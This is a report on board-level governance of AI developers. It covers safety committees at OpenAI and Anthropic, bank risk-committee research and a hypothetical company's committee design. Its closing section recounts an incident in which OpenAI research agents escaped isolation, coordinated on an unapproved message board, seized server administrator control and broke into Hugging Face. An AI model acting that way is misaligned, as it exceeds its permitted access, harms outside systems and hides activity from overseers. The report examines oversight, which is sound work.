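Directors who need shareholders' votes to keep their seats have a reason to take more risk than the public would want, because much of the harm from a risky release would fall on outsiders. Pressure from shareholders can come quickly. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price and closed the day 17% above it, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A board that had to satisfy investors every quarter would find it hard to announce that a biology test had delayed the next flagship model by six months.

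Takeovers are another reason. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the company. A buyer who wanted Anthropic's models without its safety rules could make a similar offer, but the trust and the founders could refuse it.

Insulation also lets a company give up revenue. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Each would have needed its own tests and safeguards. Anthropic made this choice before it had public shareholders. A similar choice may be harder now, even though those shareholders can't outvote the founders.

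Founder control doesn't seem to have hurt investors much in general. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control. The figures also cover only shareholder returns, and a company can do very well for its shareholders while harming other people.

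### The case that no one can hold them to account

The same protection covers directors who neglect safety. A Los Angeles Times columnist wrote that Anthropic's shareholders could do nothing if its managers were not up to the job.

Meta's record is the best evidence for this worry, because shareholders who noticed a danger there had no way to force the board to act on it. They raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The shareholders may not have had the right remedies, and many investors at other companies ignore such problems entirely.

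People who appoint one another can also come to think alike. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told La Nación that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" may not ask the right questions about what benefits the public. A trust that chooses its own members has no built-in way to correct this, and a nonprofit board that chooses its own members has little.

Insulated directors still face some accountability. Shareholders can sue over a failure of oversight, and state attorneys general supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. Gadinis also expects a listed company to disclose more, because investors and reporters will keep asking questions. But lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and disclosure helps only if someone has the power to act on it.

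The two arguments are more compatible than they seem, because the first is a reason to keep shareholders from removing directors who act cautiously, while the second is a reason to let someone else remove directors who don't do their job. That person or body needs to have no financial stake in the company, and most trustees or foundation directors should not sit on the board they are judging. Anthropic's trustees come closer to this than OpenAI's Foundation does, but they control one seat too few. When Anthropic announced the trust, it gave the company and some long-standing stockholders, but not the public, the right to enforce the trust agreement.

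Larkfield could set up a trust with the sole right to elect and remove four of its seven directors, and publish the trust agreement in full. Its charter could also provide that if one of those seats stays empty for more than 90 days, the other directors elected by the trust share the missing vote, which Delaware law allows. The trustees would also need to know what they were judging. Anthropic's charter required the company to warn its trust before certain events, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Larkfield would send its trustees the full inventory once a year, so they could ask the directors about anything on it.

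## Setting up the safety committee and its powers

Even a board that is hard to dismiss must decide which of its members will oversee the models and what those members can order the company to do. It usually records these decisions in a committee charter, a board document separate from the company's charter. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one safety committee for everything they build, but a company with several model lines could divide the work in other ways.

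### Four ways to divide the work

Under Larkfield's tier rules, directors review six releases a year before anyone can use the model. Suppose the company also changes each of its four shared components twice a year and directors review each change, for a total of 14 reviews. For each review, a director reads for six hours and then spends an hour and a half in a meeting. These figures are assumptions, useful only for comparing the designs.

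If the full board did the reviews, all seven directors would hear about every shared component, and none could claim that safety was someone else's job. But safety would compete for time with budgets, lawsuits and hiring, as it did at Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. A chief executive who sits on the board would also vote on her own launches.

A single committee of four independent directors cuts the total work by more than 40%, because the other three directors don't take part. If a classifier failed on the flagship, the same four people would learn of it and could ask how it was working on the coding agent. The main weakness is that the flagship may take up most of their attention, leaving little time for the small model.

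If each line had its own committee of three, each committee would come to know its model well, but they would duplicate reviews of the shared components. Every change to the base model, the test environment or the monitoring system would go to four committees, and changes to the classifiers would go to three. Eight component reviews would become 30, and seven directors would have to fill 12 seats. The committees might also disagree, with one approving a new classifier for the flagship and another rejecting it for the coding agent. Larkfield could avoid the duplication and disagreement by leaving shared components out of the committees' charters, but then nobody would review them.

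Larkfield could also keep one committee of four and give each line a lead director. The lead would read everything about that line, while the others would read a summary that takes two hours. The chair would lead on shared components. One director could lead on both the small model and the coding agent, since Larkfield builds the agent from the small model. The whole committee would still vote, so a lead director couldn't approve a release alone. But the other directors might stop asking questions, or a lead director might grow too close to the team she follows. Rotating the leads every two years would help with both problems.

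| Design | Reviews a year | Directors' hours a year | Who reviews shared components | Who answers for a missed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 14 | 735 | All seven directors | All seven directors |
| One committee of four | 14 | 420 | The committee | Its four members |
| A committee of three for each line | 36 | 810 | Three or four committees each time | Unclear, if the fault is in a shared component |
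| One committee of four with lead directors | 14 | 252 | The committee, led by its chair | The lead director first, then the committee |

Based on these numbers, one committee with lead directors suits Larkfield best, as long as the summaries are accurate. A developer with only one or two models would gain little from lead directors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, about two weeks after the departure of the two leaders of the company's team on controlling very capable AI. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety practices and recommend changes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to review practices he was responsible for.

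Altman left the committee later that year, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report from Tweakers, describes how OpenAI made the group an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria. According to O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (2025), the committee had four members in November 2025. All except Kolter also sat on the board of the company whose releases they might have to delay. Paul Christiano has since joined the committee, and like Kolter he has no vote on the company's board.

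Kolter told O'Brien that OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They still matter because, under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit must now give notice before any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

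The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. For a company with many model lines, this may be its most useful power. A cheap model that attackers can easily hijack may fall far below the thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a committee that could only enforce the thresholds would have to allow its release.

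The committee's power over models that never reach the public is less clear. It oversees "model development and deployment", which should include training and testing, but the strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release. OpenAI had no release pending for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so the committee might not have had the power to stop those tests. The memorandum also requires the company's board to have an audit and risk committee, but it has no rule for dividing security problems between the two committees.

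Managers make the everyday decisions. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The safety committee can step in, but otherwise the release goes ahead. This seems inconsistent with an approval right, which would normally require the company to ask first and wait for an answer. The contract might settle whether the company has to do so, but it is secret. The difference matters at a company that releases more than three models a month, because a committee that has to step in to stop a release will probably miss some of them.

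OpenAI may change this arrangement. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The changes it described then were mostly technical, such as closer monitoring during development and tougher safeguards in training. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to class Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. A revised framework could require the committee to approve every model classed as Critical.

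### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's committee is smaller, and its powers are less clear. KSL reports that its only members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the committee helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. Before each release, an internal team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use.

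Under Anthropic's scaling policy, managers normally make the final decision, and the board and the trust need to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks created by other developers. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic gets those approvals before it proceeds, and how managers, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such decisions. Anthropic once described its board as ultimately responsible for signing off on new frontier models. The board may have lost some of that role since, or Anthropic may just describe it differently now.

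With two members, the committee can also deadlock. By default, a Delaware committee needs a majority of its members to meet and a majority of those present to act, so both members have to attend and agree. (A company's bylaws can let one member pick another director to stand in for an absent colleague.) A disagreement between Narasimhan and Liddell would block a release that needs the committee's approval, but would allow one that goes ahead unless the committee votes to stop it.

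Outside shareholders could do little to make the trust use its powers. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in late October, and Sharma reports that few shareholders can go to court over it. An investor or group needs at least 10% of the votes, not counting the trustees' shares or the founders' special share, and must have held them for a year. At Anthropic's valuation when it listed, such a stake would probably cost well over $100 billion.

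### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

These three companies had board committees for many kinds of risk long before they built large language models, and they have mostly added AI to those committees' work. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee used to handle most of the risks that reached the board, from privacy to competition. In 2025, to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust troubles, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. That committee, the audit committee or a new one could oversee the safety of Google DeepMind's models.

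Meta has an audit and risk oversight committee and a separate privacy committee. It agreed to create the privacy committee in 2019 as part of a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had accused it of misleading users about their data. The FTC insisted on two unusual protections: removing a committee member takes a supermajority, and only the committee, not the chief executive, can remove the compliance officers who run the privacy program. Meta could give a safety committee the same protections without waiting for a regulator to demand them.

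Microsoft assigned responsible AI to its environmental, social and public policy committee, while its audit committee has dealt with security risks. This division made sense when the main worries about AI were bias and privacy. It works less well for a coding agent that attackers can hijack, because both committees could reasonably claim the problem or leave it to the other. Under the White House accord, which Microsoft did not sign, Google and Meta have promised an independent committee to oversee their AI controls.

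### What US rules require of banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to require risk committees at large bank holding companies. A 2019 revision set the threshold at $50 billion in assets. The committee must have a board-approved written charter, meet at least four times a year, and keep records. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large financial company, and the chair must be an independent director.

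Bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets face stricter rules. Their risk committee must deal only with risk, so the bank can't give that work to its audit committee. The committee reports directly to the board and gets a report at least once a quarter from the chief risk officer, an executive who measures and controls risk across the company. That officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive. California's and New York's AI laws have no comparable requirements.

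The best-known evidence on whether such controls help predates the rule. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), studied a little over 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index included whether the company had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the risk committee's independent directors had banking experience, and how often the committee met.

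Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and did better for shareholders. They also had less "tail risk", measured by how far a company's stock fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

These are correlations, and a cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes differences that stay constant. It doesn't remove the effects of other changes, such as a new, more careful chief executive who could strengthen the risk team and sell the risky assets in the same year. The banks in the study also chose their own controls, and a bank that sets up a committee only because the law requires it may benefit less.

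For AI developers, the study supports having a senior risk officer with real standing more than it supports having a committee, because much of the index concerns that officer. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 suggests the same. The bank had the risk committee that the rule required, but it had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022.

### Scope and access

Larkfield's board can use parts of all these arrangements in its own committee's charter. The charter should cover every model and shared component in the inventory, from the start of a large training run until the company stops using the model. It should name training, testing and internal use, since a power to halt "releases" may not cover them. It should also cover subsidiaries and give the safety committee any matter that another committee might claim. Otherwise the safety and audit committees could each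 assume that the other was handling a break-in by a test agent, and neither might act for weeks.

Members also need access to any record, to any employee without a manager in the room, and to the outside firms that run tests for the company. Kolter can attend OpenAI's board meetings and gets whatever its directors get on safety, but if managers leave something out of the directors' papers, he won't see it either. Larkfield's charter lets members ask staff directly for the original test results and try a model themselves before they vote.

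### Powers to delay, change and halt

The most important thing to settle is what happens if the committee does nothing. Under Larkfield's tier rules, top-tier releases and component changes already cannot proceed without the committee's approval. The charter also lets the committee put a model on hold while it reviews a lower-tier decision about that model.

A committee with this power could block a model by never making a decision. Larkfield gives the committee ten working days to decide after it receives a complete file. If it hasn't decided by then, the question goes to the full board, and the model stays on hold.

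The committee can also require changes, such as a stronger classifier or a smaller group of users, and it sets the conditions for lifting a hold. A hold on a shared component applies to every model line that uses it, so the head of one line can't keep using a faulty classifier to meet a launch date. The committee can't order managers to release a model they want to withhold.

Sharma argues that companies should specify who can override a pause and require that person to record the reasons before the release. At Larkfield only the full board can override the committee. This takes four votes, and the chief executive, who is one of the seven directors, can't vote. Four of the other six directors sit on the committee, so at least two committee members would have to support the override. The board could therefore settle a dispute within the committee but couldn't overrule three members who agreed.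 Larkfield would need to put this rule in the company's charter, because a simple majority of directors could otherwise repeal it.

Sharma also wants clear consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard. Larkfield cancels the year's bonus of any executive who does so, and the committee has to tell the full board within a day. Larkfield also requires five of the seven directors to agree before the board can remove a committee member, a rule borrowed from Meta's privacy committee. Without that protection, an angry majority could replace the members instead of overriding their decisions.

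### Budget and advisers

Directors will hesitate to order a delay if they haven't planned for its cost. Sharma suggests that before a launch is approved, the chief financial officer should model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the promises to customers the company might break. Suppose Larkfield expects its next flagship to earn $40 million a month and can't cancel $10 million a month in computing contracts. A 90-day delay would put off about $120 million in revenue while the company still paid about $30 million for computing. If Larkfield has enough in reserve to cover this, the committee can decide on the test results alone.

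The committee also needs advisers who don't work for the managers it oversees. Since 2002, US law has let the audit committees of listed companies hire their own lawyers and experts at the company's expense. A safety committee has this right only if the board grants it.

A committee that relies on a company's internal safety team could lose its main source of analysis, because executives can usually reorganize such a team without asking the board. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire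 staff.

Under the California memorandum, the company must give OpenAI's nonprofit the staff and research access that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about how much that is, the nonprofit's board decides. This could give the safety committee a good deal of expert help, but the experts would still be the company's employees. Larkfield pays for two full-time advisers who answer only to its safety committee, and for outside tests that the committee chooses. Only the full board can cut that budget.

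### Quorum and urgent decisions

The California memorandum contains no rule on how many members of OpenAI's committee must attend or what happens in an emergency. For Larkfield's committee of four, Delaware's default would be a quorum of three. If only three came, two of them could approve a new flagship. Larkfield therefore requires three votes in favor regardless of attendance, so any two members can block a release by not voting for it.

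Like the full board, a committee can act without a meeting only if every member agrees in writing. This is a sensible safeguard for approvals but too slow for emergencies. OpenAI designed its newer monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Four directors with other jobs can't assemble that fast, so the staff on duty must be able to stop a model without asking anyone.

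Larkfield's charter also lets any one member order a hold of up to 72 hours. Delaware law allows this because a committee can delegate its powers to a one-member subcommittee. The full committee must meet before the hold expires to decide whether to extend it. No member can approve a release or lift a hold alone.

Restarting a test deserves as much care as stopping one. The attack on Hugging Face came after OpenAI had stopped its cybersecurity tests and restarted them. At Larkfield, staff who stop a test after a serious incident need the committee's approval to restart it. This rule will sometimes delay harmless research for a day or two.

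### Reporting to the full board

The three directors outside the committee still owe the company a duty of oversight, so they need to know what the committee is doing. To avoid the lack of reporting that shareholders alleged at SolarWinds, Larkfield's committee sends the board a written report within a week of every meeting. The report lists each decision with the votes and any dissent, the conditions of every hold still in force, and anything the committee requested from managers but did not receive.

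## Choosing directors: skills, independence and time

A safety committee's powers are of little use if its members can't understand test results, stand to gain from a launch, or have no time to read the documents they're given. Suitable people are hard to find. CLS Blue Sky Blog cites surveys in which only 23% of directors called themselves fluent in AI and two-thirds said their boards didn't know enough about it. Most of those directors probably serve at companies that use AI rather than develop it, but AI developers recruit directors from much the same pool.

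### What the members need to know

Many boards keep a skills matrix, a table of the skills they need and the directors who have them. A safety committee should also distinguish the knowledge its members need from the expertise it can hire. It can hire people to run a test, trace a break-in or write a legal opinion, but only its members can vote. For each skill, at least one member has to know enough to notice a weak answer, choose a suitable expert and decide what to do when two experts disagree.

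| Skill | What at least one director must be able to do | What the committee can hire |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and alignment | Judge whether a test supports the conclusion that managers draw from it | People to design and run tests |
| Security | Ask how staff know that a test environment is really isolated | Teams that try to break in or out |
| Running many regulated products | See when a fault in one product could also affect others | Specialists in a particular rule or market |
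| Incident investigation | Tell one person's mistake from the weakness that let it cause harm | Forensic investigators |
| Audit | Decide which of managers' claims need checking | Auditors to check them |
| Law | Know what the company must report and which decisions belong to the board | Outside lawyers |
| User groups | Ask who uses each line and whom it could hurt | User panels, researchers, child-safety specialists |

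Experience of running many products is useful on the board of a company with several model lines, though a company with only one model could manage without it. Drug companies often make several medicines in one factory, so their managers are used to asking which other products a contaminated ingredient has reached. A director with the same habit would ask whether a classifier failure on one model line also affects the others.

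User groups differ most between model lines. Larkfield's coding agent serves programmers, while its small model might end up in a children's homework app. Four directors can't represent every group, so the committee would rely on complaints and user panels for much of its knowledge of users.

The committee needs more than one member with machine learning expertise. If only one member can follow a technical argument, the others will tend to defer to her, and the committee's vote will reflect one person's opinion. Larkfield looks for two experts. One of them should be the chair, who leads on shared components.

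### The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

Fortune (2024) listed four members of OpenAI's committee when it became independent: Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Inside Philanthropy confirmed in August 2026 that Kolter and Nakasone were still on it. D'Angelo and Seligman were still on the Foundation's board and presumably on the committee. Paul Christiano joined in September.

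Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. According to OpenAI, his research covers alignment, the robustness of classifiers and automated ways to test models. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation says he has evaluated advanced models for the US government, including for abilities that affect national security.

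Nakasone, a retired general, led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Seligman was Sony's general counsel. D'Angelo is the chief executive of Quora, which runs a question-and-answer site and a chatbot service called Poe.

Anthropic's committee consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board on April 14, 2026, according to R&D World (2026). Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Liddell was chief financial officer at Microsoft and then at General Motors before he worked in the White House.

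| Skill | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and alignment | Kolter, Christiano | None evident |
| Security | Nakasone | None evident |
| Running many regulated products | None evident | Narasimhan |
| Incident investigation | Nakasone, for cyberattacks | Possibly Narasimhan, for the side effects of medicines |
| Audit | None evident | Liddell |
| Law | Seligman | None evident |
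| User groups | D'Angelo, for the general public | Narasimhan, for patients and doctors |

"None evident" means the members' public biographies don't show the experience. A member may know more than a short biography suggests, and either committee may have advisers it hasn't announced.

The two committees have nearly opposite strengths. Anthropic's could probably judge whether the company handles its models the way a careful drug maker handles its medicines. But it would need help with a technical dispute, such as whether the training error that exposed the models' written reasoning to grading had done any harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could explain the dispute to the committee, but he is also responsible for the training. thezvi describes the trust that elected both members as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the members' public biographies suggest the same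 is true of the committee. The trust could use its next appointment to add someone who knows machine learning or security.

OpenAI might fill one of its gaps with someone already on its board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined in 2024 after running the Gates Foundation, earlier led product development at the biotechnology company Genentech. Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. But Vince now runs the bank BNY, which buys OpenAI's services, so appointing him would add experience but somewhat reduce independence.

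Neither committee has a member publicly known for work on child safety. This matters more for OpenAI because teenagers use ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain notes that Florida's attorney general has sued the company over how it protects them.

### Evidence from banks and medical products

Nobody appears to have studied how the membership of an AI developer's safety committee affects its decisions. Research on banks suggests that expertise alone doesn't make a board cautious.

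In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson studied US bank holding companies from 2003 to 2008. They looked at how many of each bank's independent directors had worked in banking, investing or corporate finance, or had similar experience. Banks with more of these experts took more risk before the financial crisis, by both balance-sheet and stock-price measures. They did slightly better than other banks before the crisis and much worse during it.

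Minton and colleagues tested whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted, and found that this didn't account for the result. They think the experts understood the risks and supported taking them because shareholders stood to gain. The causation could also run the other way, since a bank with a complicated, risky business has more reason to recruit people who understand it.

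At an AI developer, directors' aims matter as well as their knowledge. A machine learning expert who believes that faster progress is worth the danger might approve a release that a less knowledgeable director would have questioned. Experts can also be worried about the danger. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% risk within three. He described the figures as subjective beliefs, and he doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. A board should therefore ask candidates which past releases they would have stopped, and why.

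Companies that recall medical products face a decision closer to the committee's own, which is whether to withdraw something already on sale. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (2021), by Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball, Corinne Post and David Ketchen, examined 4,271 recalls by 92 listed companies between 2002 and 2013. For the most dangerous defects, companies with at least one woman on the board took 28 fewer days, or 35% less time, to decide on a recall after learning of the defect than companies with all-male boards. For the least dangerous defects, where companies have more discretion, those with women on the board made 120% more recalls.

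These are associations too. A company that appoints women may also have better managers or a more careful culture, and more recalls could reflect more defects. The result still suggests that who sits on a board can affect how fast the company reacts to bad news, even though few directors of these companies would have handled a recall themselves. Anthropic's committee has two men, and Seligman is the only woman among the five people believed to be on OpenAI's.

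### Customers, investors and government advisers

Before Christiano joined, OpenAI's Foundation had ten directors, and Not For Private Gain found that six had commercial ties to the company or its market. Vince, David Vélez, who leads the digital bank Nubank, and Bret Taylor, the chair, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's Poe is also a major customer. Sam Altman has investments in companies that supply or work with OpenAI. Adebayo Ogunlesi is head of Global Infrastructure Partners and a senior executive at the investment firm BlackRock (OpenAI, 2025). His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.

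A customer whose product runs on a cheap model would suffer if the committee stopped that model, and an investor in data centers gains when demand for AI grows. None of this shows that any director has put business first. Only one of the six, D'Angelo, is among the publicly known members of the safety committee. At Anthropic, loops lists one director, Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred stock elected before the company went public and who isn't on its safety committee.

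At a company with several model lines, a director may have a conflict of interest over only one. A director whose own company buys only Larkfield's coding agent could vote on the flagship and sit out decisions about the agent. Recusal works poorly for components the lines share. A hold on the shared classifiers would also stop the agent, so the director would have to sit out some of the committee's most important votes.

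Government advisers have a different problem, because they owe loyalty to two institutions. Christiano is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests advanced models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, in that role he will recuse himself from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations is sensible, since a rival's test result could also affect OpenAI, but the government loses an experienced evaluator while he remains free to vote on OpenAI's own models. He may also know confidential things about rivals' models that he can't mention in committee.

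A board seat can also make it harder for a critic to speak openly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* took his new association with OpenAI as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. But directors do have to keep company secrets, so he will probably say less about OpenAI in public, even if he tells the company more.

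### Tests stricter than the stock exchange's

Stock-exchange rules on independence mainly protect shareholders from managers. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director can't count as independent if she is an executive of a business whose payments to or from the company exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more, in any of the past three years. thezvi reports that Anthropic had revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026. At that revenue, a customer could pay Anthropic $1.7 billion a year and the customer's chief executive would still pass this test.

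For a director to count as independent, the rest of the board must also decide that she has no relationship that would interfere with her judgment. OpenAI isn't listed, but its agreements with the two attorneys general similarly leave that decision to its board. Directors therefore judge the independence of colleagues, some of whom have ties like their own.

Nasdaq doesn't treat owning stock as a conflict. Large US companies usually pay directors more in stock than in cash so that they will care about the share price. Directors on a safety committee can therefore lose money by delaying a release. Suppose a Larkfield director gets $100,000 a year in cash and holds $2 million in stock. If delaying the flagship cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $200,000 on paper, or two years' cash pay. If she had to keep the stock until several years after she left the board, she would have a reason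 to worry about a late disaster, but mostly about its cost to shareholders.

Larkfield applies four rules to its safety committee:

- No member can be an executive or major owner of a rival, an investor, or any customer or supplier that exchanges more than $200,000 a year with Larkfield.
- No member can have worked for Larkfield in the past five years.
- Members get a fixed cash fee and own no Larkfield stock.
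- The trustees who elect most of Larkfield's directors decide whether a candidate passes, and publish their reasons.

These rules would exclude some useful people. At OpenAI, they would almost certainly remove D'Angelo, who has been on the board since 2018 and knows the company's history better than most. Anthropic started selling a version of Claude for the life sciences in October 2025. If Novartis spends more than $200,000 a year on it or any other Anthropic product, the first rule would remove Narasimhan, the only member of either committee whose biography shows experience with many regulated products. A developer that can't replace such a person could keep them as a non-voting adviser.

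### A time budget

For Larkfield's 22 releases a year, the board estimates the following hours for each member of the safety committee.

| Work | Times a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of top-tier releases | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| Brief looks at the other releases | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Quarterly reviews of the inventory, tiers and holds | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Incidents | 5 | 6 | 30 |
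| Total | | | 158 |

Members spend one hour on each lesser release, reading a summary and deciding whether to look more closely. They spend 12 hours on a top-tier release, including time to question the testers and try the model. The simpler comparison of committee designs left out that time.

Twelve hours is a modest estimate for a top-tier review, since just reading Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would take more than ten hours at two minutes a page. If each top-tier review took 20 hours, the total would rise to 206 hours.

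The budget also leaves out the eight changes a year to shared components. Under the assumptions used to compare committee designs, these would add 60 hours for the chair, for a total of 218, and 28 hours for each of the other members, for a total of 186.

Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors have usually found that directors of US public companies spend around 250 hours a year on each board, including committee work. The 158 hours alone would use up more than 60% of that. If Larkfield's ordinary board business takes another 150 hours, most members of the safety committee need 336 hours a year and the chair needs 368.

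That is a lot for a part-time job, though there is a precedent at large banks. After the 2008 crisis, the British government asked David Walker, a former banker, to review how banks were run. He recommended that several of a major bank's outside directors spend at least 30 to 36 days a year on the role. Most members of Larkfield's committee would need 42 eight-hour days.

Directors who take on too much seem to oversee companies less well. In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani studied about 500 large US companies from 1989 to 1995. They called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable, had lower market values relative to the book value of their assets, and were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. When a busy director left, the share price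 tended to rise, which suggests that investors thought the company was better off. These price rises also make it less plausible that weak companies simply attract busy directors.

For several of the people who oversee AI developers, the main demand on their time is a full-time job, which a count of directorships would miss. Narasimhan runs Novartis and serves on the boards of a university, a medical school and an industry association, according to Anthropic. D'Angelo runs Quora. An extra 336 hours a year is about six and a half hours a week, and incidents can happen when members are busy with other work. Larkfield therefore requires its chair to have no full-time job, limits the other members to two outside boards, and states the expected hours in each appointment letter. It also asks members to record their hours so that the board can correct the estimate after a year.

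### Staff who work for the committee

Longer hours won't solve the problem if the number of model lines keeps growing. Larkfield's four members spend a total of 632 hours a year on the work in the table. Its two full-time advisers provide about 3,600 hours, or 1,800 each. The advisers can read every test report, repeat a calculation and sit in on a test, while the directors concentrate on decisions. They can also fill gaps in the skills matrix, so Larkfield hires one who has tested advanced models and one who has investigated security incidents.

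In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires in March, but those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It also had no chief executive. The campaign doubts that a committee made up only of part-time directors can deal with incidents as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

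Company employees could already be doing a good deal of work for the committee that outsiders can't see, because OpenAI hasn't published its agreement to supply the nonprofit with staff. Part-time directors can also act without a large staff. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish figures for the committee's money and staff, so the public can see whether they grow as the company does.

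Directors who trust their advisers may stop reading the original test results, which lets the advisers decide, through their summaries, what the committee discusses. An adviser who hopes for a better-paid job on the flagship model may avoid annoying the people who could hire her. Larkfield's model lines can't hire an adviser until two years after she leaves the committee. For each top-tier review, one director, chosen at random, reads the test results before seeing the advisers' summary.

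## Getting reliable information to the board

A safety committee can use its time and powers well only if it hears about problems early enough. In May 2026, staff at OpenAI noticed AI agents doing things the company had tried to prevent. More than six weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. Several teams saw warnings during that time, but there is no public record of any director hearing about them before the break-in.

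### Warnings at OpenAI

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents running on these models were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On May 12, one of them left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, turning the server into an unapproved message board. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

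The next warning came on June 27, when a security monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They too saw that agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had taken administrator control of the server on June 26.

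The agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found the administrator-level intrusion. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which incidentally erased the message board. OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders of this response, although one team had seen it in May and another in June. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

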